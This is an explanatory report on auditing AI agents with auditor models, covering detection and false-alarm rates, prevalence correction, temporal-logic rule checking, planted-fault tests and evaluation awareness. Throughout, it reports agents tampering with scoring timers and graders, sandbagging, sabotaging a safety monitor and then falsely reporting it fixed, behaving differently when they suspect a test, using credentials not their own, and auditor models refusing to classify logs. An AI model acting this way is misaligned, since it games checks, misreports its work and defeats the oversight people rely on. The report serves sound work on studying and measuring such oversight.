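MALT has 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working on 403 software and research tasks. People reviewed 2,690 of them and found that 1,676 contained some labelled behaviour and 1,014 were harmless. METR presumed that the remaining 8,229 were harmless, but estimates that about 6% of those labels are wrong. A perfect auditor model would flag those mislabelled transcripts and appear to have a false alarm rate of about 6%. METR therefore reported performance only on the reviewed transcripts.

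Each auditor model gave a score from 0 (definitely no misbehaviour) to 10 (definitely misbehaviour), with a reason. Asking instead for several yes-or-no votes cost more and did not work noticeably better. Given a transcript with reward hacking and a harmless one, the best model scored the one with reward hacking higher about 96% of the time. For sandbagging, the figure was 91%.

An auditor needs to know how much misbehavior a model detects at a false alarm rate that staff can handle. METR estimated that its staff could handle a rate of about 5% during an evaluation. At that rate, the best models detected 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging.

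The auditor models missed some obvious cases. One agent, asked to make a program run faster, tampered with the clock used for scoring so that it recorded only a thousandth of the real time. The agent explained the trick in a comment in its code. The auditor, o4-mini, gave the transcript a score of 0 and wrote that the agent had made valid improvements without interfering with any timers.

METR cautions that strong performance on MALT is neither sufficient nor necessary for detecting real-world risks. The natural examples are few and lack variety. Only 103 transcripts contain natural reward hacking, which makes the estimates noisy, and none contain severe natural sandbagging. METR produced 1,505 sandbagging transcripts by instructing a model to, for example, sabotage its task or imitate a weaker model without getting caught. The model often mentioned these instructions in its reasoning, so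 another model edited those mentions to make the behaviour look like the agent's own idea. The sandbagging in these transcripts is often obvious, and an agent that was really trying to hide it might do much better. Some sandbagging may be impossible to detect from a transcript, because a good imitation of a weaker model looks like that model's honest work.

The sandbagging result is also weaker because an auditor model could have told the prompted transcripts from the harmless ones partly by how the agents write. All 1,505 prompted transcripts came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while 988 of the 1,014 reviewed harmless ones came from Claude Opus 4 or Claude Sonnet 4. Telling the auditor model which agent had produced the transcript made no difference, but a model can respond to a style without knowing whose it is.

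An auditor can't assume that another model will match these rates either. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured the miss rates and false alarm rates of 22 models on 3,010 labelled cases from question answering, code generation and reasoning, and found that the rates varied substantially between models.

### Newer models on the same transcripts

In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) reran the MALT tests in October 2026 with two of the original auditor models (GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano) and three newer ones (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash). They kept the prompt as close as possible to the original for a fair comparison, and added a second dataset, of risky behaviour by agents working for users outside the laboratory.

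At a 5% false alarm rate, the strongest models detected nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. OpenTools' news summary, *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, gives figures of 98% for GPT-5 on reward hacking and 71% to 81% for sandbagging. In one transcript that every model caught, OpenAI's o3 had to build a system to solve a programming-contest problem. The model identified a software library that it shared with the grader and edited the scoring function so that every submission would pass.

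GPT-5 was also the best auditor model in the 2025 tests, so the rise from 87% to 98% is probably not due to newer models. METR had run GPT-5 with extended reasoning turned off and has publicly released only part of MALT, so the settings or the transcripts may have differed. A detection rate applies only to the model, settings and logs used to measure it, and an auditor who changes any of these has to measure the rate again. Detection of sandbagging barely improved in a year, as one would expect if some transcripts contain too little evidence for any reader to detect it.

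Two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to classify the logs. Hall and Thompson suspected a different prompt would have worked but did not try one, to keep the results comparable. In a live audit, refusals can do harm if the software records them as "no breach found". If a model detects 80% of the breaches in the transcripts it classifies but refuses to classify a tenth of the transcripts that contain one, its overall detection rate falls to 72%. Refusals may also be more common for transcripts about hacking or stolen passwords, which are the ones the auditor most needs to check. The auditor should count refusals separately and give the refused transcripts to another model or a person.

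Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested are not a feasible way to catch nearly every case of misbehaviour, but are extremely useful for estimating how common it is. The arithmetic of rare breaches supports the first conclusion, but the second holds only under certain conditions.

### Thresholds and rare breaches

Suppose 200 of the company's 10,000 transcripts contain a breach of the credential rule, and the auditor model has a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%. It flags 160 of the 200 breaches and 490 of the 9,800 harmless transcripts. People therefore have 650 flagged transcripts to read, about a quarter of which contain a breach. The other 40 breaches are among the 9,350 transcripts the model did not flag.

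If only 10 transcripts contain a breach, the model flags 8 of them and about 500 harmless ones. Only about 1.6% of the flags are correct, although the model is as accurate as before. A reviewer would reject about 62 flags for each one she confirmed, and might be reading less carefully by the time she reached a real breach.

If *p* is the prevalence (the share of transcripts that contain a breach), *d* the detection rate and *a* the false alarm rate, then

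share of flags that are real = *pd* ÷ (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*a*)

Raising the threshold results in fewer false alarms but more missed breaches. The table shows the effect with 200 breaches. The middle row uses the example above, and the rates in the other two rows are illustrative.

| Threshold | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Transcripts flagged | Share of flags that are real | Breaches missed |
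|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 1% | 218 | 55% | 80 |
| Middle | 80% | 5% | 650 | 25% | 40 |
| Low | 95% | 20% | 2,150 | 9% | 10 |

An auditor who wants a list of confirmed breaches might choose the high threshold. If she wants to miss as few breaches as possible, she needs the low one and enough people to read 2,150 transcripts. In practice, moving the threshold from 3 to 7 may change very little, because the auditor models in the MALT tests rarely gave scores other than 0 or 10. GPT-5 used the middle of the scale more than the other models did.

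### Reading the flags and sampling the rest

The threshold often depends on how much time people have to read. According to Help Net Security, people at Anthropic read roughly thirty summaries a week from the system that monitors the company's internal coding agents. At that pace, reading even just the summaries of 650 flags would take about five months.

To estimate how many breaches the model missed, the auditor has people read a random sample of the unflagged transcripts in full. Suppose 40 of the 9,350 unflagged transcripts contain a breach and she samples 500. She should expect to find about two, which would give an estimate of 2 ÷ 500 × 9,350, or about 37 missed breaches. This is close to the true figure of 40, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to about 135, and about one such sample in nine would contain no breach.

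The agents must not be able to predict which transcripts people will read. Gans and Holden used a mathematical model to study when random audits deter AI agents that can conceal misconduct. In their model, even rare audits can deter every type of agent if the evidence survives attempts to conceal it and the agents can't learn in advance which runs the auditor will check. The model also implies that stronger auditing leaves any remaining violations better hidden. If real agents behave this way, a detection rate measured before they knew about the audit will overstate the share of violations caught afterwards.

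### Estimating how common breaches are

An auditor who only wants to know how common breaches are does not have to identify each one. She can work backwards from the share of transcripts that the model flagged. That share consists of the breaches it detected and its false alarms:

flagged share = *pd* + (1 − *p*)*a*

Solving for *p* gives (flagged share − *a*) ÷ (*d* − *a*). The usual way to write this uses the specificity, which is one minus the false alarm rate:

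prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (detection rate + specificity − 1)

In the example with 200 breaches, the model flagged 650 of the 10,000 transcripts, or 6.5%. The corrected rate is (0.065 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.015 ÷ 0.75 = 0.02, or 2%, which matches the true prevalence. Without the correction, the auditor would have reported more than three times as many breaches as there were. Epidemiologists use the same formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to correct for imperfect medical tests.

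When breaches are rare, most flags are false alarms, so the estimated prevalence depends heavily on the false alarm rate. With the same 650 flags, a false alarm rate of 4% would imply a prevalence of 3.3%, and a rate of 6% would imply 0.7%. Even a test on about 1,000 harmless transcripts, roughly the number that people reviewed for MALT, can establish a rate of 5% only to within about 1.3 percentage points either way, so the prevalence could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 3.7%. The auditor would do better to ignore the model and have people read 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts. If they found 20 breaches, the 95% confidence interval for the prevalence would be about 1.2% to 3.1%.

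The correction can fail in other ways:

- If the detection rate equals the false alarm rate, the denominator is zero. The model flags breaches no more often than harmless transcripts, so its flags contain no information about prevalence.
- If breaches are very rare, the estimate can be negative. With 10 breaches in 10,000 transcripts, random variation in the number of false alarms would produce a negative estimate about a third of the time, even if the auditor knew both error rates exactly.
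- If the error rates came from logs unlike the ones in the audit, the estimate will be biased. Suppose the company's agents hide their breaches better than the agents in the test did, and the model detects only 40% of them. It would flag 570 transcripts, and an auditor who still assumed a detection rate of 80% would report a prevalence of 0.9% instead of 2%.

The method works better for tracking changes. If the flagged share rises from 6.5% to 8%, prevalence has risen by about two percentage points. A small error in the assumed false alarm rate hardly affects this result, as long as the true rate has stayed the same. That rate may change if the company changes the model that runs its agents. Help Net Security notes that a monitoring system keeps judging a new model by rules that fit the old one until someone updates them.

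For a single archive, the safest estimate combines reading every flagged transcript with reading a sample of the unflagged ones. People confirm 160 breaches among the 650 flagged transcripts, and the sample of 500 unflagged transcripts suggests about 37 more, for a total of about 197. Sampling uncertainty puts the total between about 165 and 295. People have to read 1,150 transcripts, but the estimate requires no assumptions about the model's error rates, and the auditor also gets a list of the 160 confirmed breaches.

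### Checking the order of events

Some rules concern the order of events. Suppose the company removes "promptly" from its rule on reporting credentials and instead says that an agent that finds a credential it was not given must not log in to any system until it has reported the find. The find and the login may be hundreds of steps apart, with or without a report between them.

*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) presents a method called TRAC (Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance), which divides this task in two. A language model labels simple events at each step, such as finding a credential or logging in. A conventional program then checks whether the order of the labels breaks the rule.

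The program needs each rule in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. This adds a few operators to the ordinary "and", "or", "not" and "if". "Always" means that a statement holds at every step from now on, "eventually" that it holds now or at some later step, and "next" that it holds at the following step. "A until B" means that B happens at some point and A holds at every step before it. The login rule becomes:

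always (if *found*, then (not *login*) until *reported*)

or, in symbols, □(*found* → (¬*login* U *reported*)). The program goes through the log in order. After each step it works out what the rest of the log must satisfy for the agent to comply:

| Step | Label | What the rest of the log must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | The original rule |
| 2 | *found* | The original rule, and no login until a report |
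| 3 | none | The original rule, and no login until a report |
| 4 | *login* | Nothing can satisfy the rule any more, so the verdict is "violated" |
| 5 | *reported* | The report comes too late to change the verdict |

If the agent had reported the credential at step 4 and logged in at step 5, it would have complied. The program also lists the steps that led to its verdict, so a person can check those few lines without reading the whole transcript.

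A rule checked against a log can be violated, satisfied or still undecided. Alamdari and colleagues give the example of a rule that a company must eventually pay every valid invoice it receives. A log that ends with an invoice unpaid does not violate this rule, because the payment could still come later. The same would be true of a rule to report every credential eventually. An auditor checking finished transcripts should therefore give such rules a deadline, such as the end of the run.

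The researchers compared TRAC with models that judged whole logs against the rules in plain English. The logs came from AI agents that delivered packages in a logistics puzzle, cooked meals in a text game and carried out a simulated science task. A typical rule was that one package should arrive before another. The researchers scored each method by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is high only if the method finds most violations and raises few false alarms. TRAC scored highest in all three settings. Even with a small model labelling the events, it outperformed the largest models judging whole logs. Giving the judges perfect labels for every step did not reliably improve their scores, so their main difficulty was apparently reasoning about the order of events.

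A second experiment supports this. Models read invented logs of random events and decided whether one event occurred and another followed at any later point. Smaller models began to make more mistakes when the two events were about 10 steps apart, and their answers became nearly random as the gap grew. The leading models handled this rule well at gaps of up to 1,000 steps, but with more complex rules they too became less accurate over longer gaps. Their accuracy also fell as the number of complex rules to check at once rose towards 20.

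The main comparison favours TRAC in one respect, because the researchers produced the correct answers by running TRAC itself on perfect labels. Wherever the English version of a rule differed in meaning from the formula, a judge that followed the English would have been marked wrong. This probably doesn't fully explain TRAC's advantage, because the researchers also tried several ways of presenting the rules to the judges and none reliably helped. In the experiment with invented logs, the models also had to work without tools. An investigator agent that can run code could write its own program to check the order of events, which the researchers suggest for future work.

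Alamdari and colleagues prove that TRAC's "violated" and "satisfied" verdicts are correct, but only if the labels are perfect. The program will not detect the violation if the model misses the find at step 2 or mistakes an unrelated message before the login for a report.

False labels are a particular danger in long transcripts, because the model has to label every step. Suppose a harmless transcript has 500 steps and the model wrongly labels 1% of steps as *found*, with independent errors. More than 99% of such transcripts will contain at least one false find, and the next login without a report will count as a violation. Keeping that share down to 5% would require an error rate of about one step in 10,000.

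People also have to choose the formula. The researchers translated the rules for two of their three settings by hand and warn that a vaguely worded requirement may be hard to express in temporal logic. For the login rule, someone would have to decide whether a comment in the agent's code counts as a report.

The original credential rule doesn't need temporal logic if the company issues all credentials before a run starts. A model can label each use of a credential, and ordinary code can check it against the list for that run. The auditor still has to measure how often the model misses or mislabels a use, but people can check single steps much faster than whole transcripts.

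## Testing the auditing tool with planted problems

To measure how often her tool misses problems, an auditor needs cases where she already knows the answer. Preparing these cases takes work, so she will want to know when she can skip them. Aircraft engineers have had to answer the same question about their own tools.

### When a tool needs a test of its own

Engineers who write aircraft software check it with other programs, and those programs can be wrong. Two industry standards, DO-178C on airborne software and DO-330 on tools, specify when engineers must qualify a tool, which means producing evidence that it works well enough for its intended use. The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, recognises both standards in its guidance *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*.

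The engineers ask whether the tool could insert an error or fail to detect one, whether it replaces or shortens some required work, and whether anyone verifies its output. AFuzion's *DO-330 Introduction* points out that most tools can introduce or miss errors and most save work, so a tool whose output nobody verifies almost always needs qualification. Without a later check to catch the tool's mistakes, the engineers can rely only on what they already know about how often it makes them.

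The amount of evidence required depends on the harm a mistake could do. Rapita Systems, a vendor of testing tools, describes five qualification levels, with level 1 the strictest. A tool that produces part of the airborne software needs level 1 if a failure of that software would be catastrophic. A tool that only checks the software needs level 5, but this rises to level 4 for the two most critical classes of software if engineers also use the tool's results to justify dropping another process.

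*Impact of DO-178C on Software Tool Qualification* (2013) describes the process in DO-330 as independent of aviation, and the process applies easily to the company with 10,000 transcripts. People verify the auditor model's flags but not most of its passes, so an auditor who wants to rely on the passes must first test the model for misses. If the company then uses the clean result to justify no longer reviewing which systems its agents can reach, the model has also replaced a second check, and the auditor should ask for stronger evidence.

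Engineers can test an ordinary checking tool one rule at a time because its makers wrote down the rules. They can't test a language model this way, because nobody can write down the rules by which it classifies a transcript as harmless. The tester has to give it many cases with known answers and count the mistakes.

### How many problems to plant

A planted problem is a fault that someone inserts on purpose, so the tester knows the tool should find it. For the credential rule, she could take transcripts that people have read and found clean, and edit some of them so that the agent logs in with a key not on its list. She would then mix these with unedited transcripts and run the auditor model with the same prompt, settings and threshold she will use in the audit.

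Suppose the model finds every planted breach. Its miss rate could still be above zero, because the next breach might be one it would have missed. If the true miss rate is *m*, the chance of finding all *n* planted problems is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *m*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 ÷ *n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. With 300 successes out of 300, the bound is just under 1%. A model that misses 1% of such breaches on average would find all 300 only about one time in twenty.

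| Planted problems, all found | 95% upper bound on the miss rate | Misses this would mean among 200 real breaches |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 126 |
| 10 | 26% | 52 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 19 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 6 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 2 |

For fewer than about 20 cases, the tester should use the exact formula, because 3 ÷ *n* overstates the bound. The same arithmetic gives an upper bound on the false alarm rate if the model flags none of *n* harmless transcripts.

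To support a miss rate below 1%, the tester needs 299 planted problems if the tool misses none of them and 473 if it misses one. She has to choose the number in advance, because if she keeps adding cases until the result looks good, she will often get there by luck. If she rewrites the prompt after a miss, she needs new planted problems, because the old ones would only show whether she had fixed the failures she knew about.

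The formula assumes that the cases are independent. If the tester makes 300 breaches by putting 30 different keys into each of 10 scripts, she has closer to 10 independent cases, because a model that detects one version of a script will probably detect the rest. Ten successes out of ten are consistent with a miss rate as high as 26%.

More seriously, the bound covers only problems like those planted. Suppose one in five real breaches involves an agent picking up a key that another agent left behind in an earlier run. If the tester planted no breach of this kind and the model misses all the real ones, its true miss rate is at least 20%, whatever the test result. Planting more problems of the kinds already tested would not reveal this. The tester has to think of the missing kind or find an example by reading transcripts the model did not flag.

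Planted problems can also be too easy to find because editing leaves traces, much as writing style may have revealed the sandbagging in MALT. A tester can check for this by making harmless edits in the same way, such as adding a login with a key that is on the list. If the auditor model flags those too, it is detecting the editing.

Real examples avoid the problem, but they may also be too easy to detect, because people tend to identify the conspicuous cases. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, built a monitor to detect cheating by models in its evaluations, and estimated its miss rate on cheating that people had identified by hand. It treated the monitor's counts as lower bounds because the monitor might have missed some cheating. Testing on both planted and real examples is better than relying on either alone.

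### Planting a fault in a model

Before a company releases a model, auditors have no logs of real work to read, so they question the model itself. To test this kind of audit, researchers train a fault into a model and see whether auditors who have not been told about it can find it.

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* described such a game in 2025. The researchers taught a model about errors in reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and trained it to exploit some of them. The model learned to do whatever it had been told reward models rate highly, including things the training had never rewarded. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three identified it. People can play such a game only once because afterwards they know the objective.

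AI auditors can start afresh on every run, and later in 2025 Anthropic tested three of them. One of them, the investigator agent, played the same game as the human teams, using chat, a search of the training data and tools for inspecting the model's internal activity. It found the hidden goal in 13% of single runs, and often stuck to an early hypothesis instead of exploring others. When the researchers ran many investigators in parallel and combined their findings in an outer process, the success rate rose to 42%.

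Pooling helps only if there is a way to pick out the correct finding. If runs are independent and each succeeds 13% of the time, ten runs will include at least one success about 75% of the time, but the correct finding will be mixed with wrong ones. A 42% success rate also means missing the problem 58% of the time, which is high for anyone who wants reassurance. If an auditor thought there was a 10% chance that a new model had a hidden goal of this kind, and the pooled investigators reported none, the auditor should still put the chance at about 6%, even if the investigators never raised false alarms.

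The evaluation agent wrote tests for a behaviour that a researcher specified. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished models that had the behaviour from models that did not. The failures were concentrated in a few subtle or rare behaviours, so the success rate was higher than 88% for most behaviours and far lower for those few. A tester who plants several kinds of problem should report a rate for each.

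The red-teaming agent held hundreds of probing conversations with each model and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. With ten cases, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 35% to 93%. A person had to review the many possibly worrying transcripts the agent produced, so the 7 out of 10 measures the combined performance of the agent and the reviewer.

Anthropic concedes that it used the hidden-goal game both to develop the investigator and to test it, which may have made the result look better than it would on a new target. The researchers also warn that planted behaviours may not be typical of the ones real models acquire.

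### Why a good tool may not help an agent

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) produced a much larger set of targets in *AuditBench*. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught each copy its behaviour through either example conversations or invented documents describing a model that behaved that way. They then used one of two methods to train each copy not to confess, which made 56 models in all.

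The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could chat with the target, and in most configurations it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it offered ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another model judged whether any was right. The researchers tried 13 tool configurations and ran each one 16 times on every target.

| Tool available besides chat | Success rate |
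|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling, used by the agent directly | 34.5–35.0% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Conversations already collected by Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Text completion gives the target raw text to continue, outside the conversation format. In user sampling, the target writes the user's next message. In prefilling, the agent writes the opening words of the target's reply. The helper model writes a varied set of prompts for the technique and returns all the results. Steering alters the target's internal activity in a direction associated with honest answers.

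Allowing ten guesses is generous, because an auditor can succeed with nine wrong accusations. All 56 targets also had a hidden behaviour, so the test did not measure how often an auditor would accuse a system that had none. The success rates are useful for comparing tools, but they are weak evidence of how far to trust an accusation.

The comparison shows that a technique can reveal the hidden behaviour and still not help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and found three causes. One was that agents often did not use a good tool. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never called it. When agents used prefilling, they often forced the target to begin with words it would probably have written anyway.

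Some tools distracted the agents. Agents that read summaries of Petri's conversations questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them asked about ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. Targets under honesty steering reported faults they did not have, and the agents followed these false leads.

In other cases the agent had the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One target became drastically more peppy as a conversation went on. The Petri summaries described its rising enthusiasm directly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy.

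So a tester has to use planted problems to test the agent, tools and instructions together.
Checking that one tool's output contains the answer does not measure how often the agent misses it. The researchers think more capable agents may need less help from a scaffold. This is plausible because their investigator was so small, but it would also need a new measurement.

The results depended as much on the target models as on the tool. Text completion with its helper model succeeded 86.6% of the time on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessing. On models trained on conversations and given the stronger training, nine of twelve tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. A tester who used only the easier targets would have greatly overestimated the tools, and nobody knows which group more closely resembles a future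 model with a real fault.

### Catching an overt saboteur

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. These saboteurs were overt, meaning they were not trained to evade an audit. Two other versions were benign. A lightweight version of the usual audit, which used an automated agent, produced about 2,100 transcripts. One researcher, who did not know which model was which, then had two hours to judge them.

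He identified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. The evidence was sometimes blatant. One saboteur, asked to repair a safety monitor that kept running out of memory, deleted every pattern the monitor searched for, so that it would detect nothing, and reported that the service was fixed.

By the formula above, catching all three saboteurs is compatible with a miss rate of up to 63%, and clearing both benign models is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 78%. These limits don't account for how strong the evidence was in each case. The strong evidence is a reason to expect the same audit to catch another saboteur as careless as these, but there is no comparable reason to expect it to catch a careful one. The saboteurs also misbehaved in some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which made them easier to find.

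The automated agent alone exposed only one of the three models. It almost always identified the sabotage in its scores and summaries of individual transcripts, but it left the sabotage out of its overall report on the other two. Their average scores were no higher than those of the benign models, which also behaved erratically at times. The researcher found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. The agent's average scores would have exposed all three models if the comparison had been with the model Anthropic released, which behaved much better.

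Tests of a tool that reads many transcripts and writes one report should therefore check whether the planted problem appears in the report. In the running example, an auditor model might flag all 20 planted breaches and then write in its summary that agents generally respected the credential rule. That summary would be accurate but would omit the breaches, which the reader needed to know about.

Auditors do worse with some other kinds of fault. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) found that auditors could not reliably distinguish models that deliberately underperformed from benign ones.

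### When the scenario causes the behaviour

*Gram* (Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, 2026) audited Google DeepMind's Gemini models without planting a fault in them. Gram extends Petri to test whether AI agents will sabotage the safeguards around them. Gemini misbehaved in about 2–3% of runs across 17 simulated scenarios that gave the models a reason to commit sabotage. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, Google DeepMind's summary of this and a related paper, gives a rate of up to 8% when the auditor model was set to attack more actively.

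The researchers also built an investigator agent to find out what was causing the misbehaviour. It changes one detail of a scenario and runs it again. In one scenario, Gemini had to summarise a budget spreadsheet that recommended replacing it. When the investigator removed a sentence about wiping the model's weights, the sabotage rate fell from 6.2% to 0.2%. In general, the rate fell close to zero when scenarios were more realistic and contained fewer nudges.

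This may mean that much of the misbehaviour was role-play, prompted by a script that practically invited it. A member of the team resisted that conclusion in a reply to readers of the summary, arguing that a model so sensitive to trigger phrases is effectively misaligned, because people will never manage to keep every such phrase out of real work. Both points are reasonable. The 2–3% is evidence that the behaviour can occur, but a poor estimate of how often it does, because the researchers chose the scenarios.

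A rate near zero raises the opposite worry, that the test could not have caught a bad model. The company's second set of tests addresses this by planting a hidden goal in some runs. The researchers gave Gemini coding tasks in real internal codebases that gave it a chance to weaken safeguards, such as reviewing an upgrade to the program that monitors models for scheming. In some runs they also added a goal to the prompt, such as obtaining legal personhood for language models. Prompting could produce sophisticated scheming, which gave the researchers a positive control for the tests. However, a model that has just read its hidden goal in a prompt may pursue it more openly, and so be easier to catch, than one that acquired the goal in training.

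### Models that suspect a test

An audit of a model supports a claim about ordinary use only if the model behaves much the same when audited as it does in ordinary use. Models now often suspect that they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warned in December that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings.

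A model can consider the possibility and still behave as it always does, so the 96% doesn't show that the test results were wrong. The auditor needs to know how much the suspicion changes behaviour, and in which direction.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment using a task that tempted the model to cheat. Adding a line to the start of the prompt, saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. The same line barely changed the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1, which fell from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work, done in a couple of days, very tentative, and the comparison covers a single task. If the result holds more widely, an audit that Fable 5.2 recognised could understate its cheating about fivefold.

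OpenAI found a gap in the other direction. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen that tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with the models' behaviour in similar situations from real coding work. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Depending on the model, they mentioned being evaluated in 57% to 84% of test runs, but in only 5% to 24% of real ones.

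The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to have mattered more than their suspicion. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61% of the time. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in its input, it succeeded 23% of the time, apparently because it took the warning for an attack. The test cases matched real ones only approximately, and six models is a small sample. But because the errors went in both directions, an auditor can't correct for suspicion by adding a fixed margin to the misbehaviour she observes.

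She can work out how much evidence would remain in the worst case. Suppose a model shows no sabotage in 2,100 audit transcripts, but in 96% of them it considers that it might be in a test. By the 3 ÷ *n* rule, the upper bound on its rate of sabotage in such situations is about 0.14% if she counts every transcript. If she discards the 96%, 84 transcripts remain and the bound rises to about 3.6%. Discarding them all is too strict if the suspicion didn't affect the model's behavior, but keeping the 84 may be too lenient, because a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

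Bad behaviour does not need to be discounted in this way. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied an incident in which Claude Mythos 5, during a UK AISI evaluation, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In replications, the model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

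The obvious remedy is to make tests more realistic. One way to measure realism is to show a model comparable transcripts from a test and from real use, and ask which is which. UK AISI has used this method in sabotage evaluations and found much more test awareness than DeepMind's team reported for Gemini. The DeepMind team, which had not tried the method, regards its results as an upper bound on awareness, because a model that knows one of two transcripts is a test has an easier task than a model that sees only the test.

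Whether agents suspect a test matters less to the auditor with 10,000 transcripts, because her agents were doing real work. Still, Hsu and Arnesen's figures suggest that some agents suspect a test even in ordinary use. Separately, the auditor model might recognise her planted problems as a test and read them more carefully than the rest. She should put a few into each ordinary batch, in the same format as everything else and at a rate not far above that of real breaches. Doing so may also give a monitor a reason to stay careful.

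### What developers can claim from these tests

According to Treutlein and colleagues, Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report cites the company's audits as evidence that current Claude models are unlikely to sabotage its work. The overt-saboteur test supports that argument for models that don't hide what they are doing. The researchers say they did not test models trained to conceal sabotage, or models that behave well whenever they notice an audit.

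Critics have focused on the second of these gaps. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, November 2026) examined Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity and reported that in 43% of audit transcripts, awareness of a test scored high enough to count as shaping a concrete choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. But the company gave little or no indication of how the choices changed, so readers couldn't tell whether the audit made the model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

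Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports that Anthropic accepts in its 2026 Risk Report that models may recognise evaluations more consistently than researchers believe, which would weaken behavioural tests as evidence of alignment. OpenAI says that models' awareness of being evaluated has already affected the results of such tests, and cites work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 by Redwood Research, a nonprofit, as an example.

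Their case for continuing is that no developer relies on audits alone. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three methods (fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits) and their limits. Monitoring covers real work, where models less often treat the situation as a test, but it can find only what has already happened. Audits can look for behaviour that has not yet occurred in use. According to Infobae, OpenAI's auditing agents have found models using credentials that were not theirs, removing validation checks that blocked their progress, and fabricating records without telling the user.

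Those findings justify the expense of the audits, but they do not measure how many other faults the agents missed. To support a claim that a model is free of some fault, a developer would need to publish how often the same audit found planted faults of that kind, including well-hidden ones, and how the model's behaviour changed when it believed it was in a test. Developers can measure that change with fairly little work, since peralice did it for one task by adding a sentence to a prompt.

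## Working out what a second checker adds

An auditor can work out how many more breaches a second checker would find by measuring how often the first misses a breach and how often both miss the same one. The result also depends on how she combines their verdicts.

### Three ways to combine two checkers

Suppose the company with 10,000 transcripts, 200 of which contain a breach, runs a second auditor model that is as accurate as the first. Each model alone misses 40 breaches (20%) and raises 490 false alarms (5% of the harmless transcripts). Assume for now that the two models' errors are unrelated.

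If a flag from either model is enough, a breach goes undetected only when both miss it. Both miss 4% of the breaches (20% of 20%), so the number missed falls from 40 to 8. False alarms nearly double, to about 956.

If both models must flag a transcript, they catch only 80% of 80% of the breaches, or 128, and miss 72. But false alarms fall from 490 to about 25.

The auditor could also have the second model review only the first one's report. If the second model rereads each flagged transcript and confirms or rejects the flag, the result is the same as requiring both models to agree, with 128 breaches caught and about 25 false alarms. Even a perfect reviewer could only remove the false alarms, because the 40 breaches that the first model missed would never reach it.

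An auditor who wants to certify that no agent broke the rule needs a flag from either model to count, but one who is about to accuse a particular agent wants both models to agree that it broke the rule. If the auditor reports only that "a second model reviewed the findings", readers can't tell whether the second model reduced the number of missed breaches or increased it.

The auditor should also compare adding a second model with lowering the first one's threshold, which is cheaper. In the earlier illustration, a low threshold cut the misses to 10 but left people with 2,150 flagged transcripts to read. Two models with unrelated errors would miss 8 and flag 1,148.

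### Why a reviewer can't recover what a report omits

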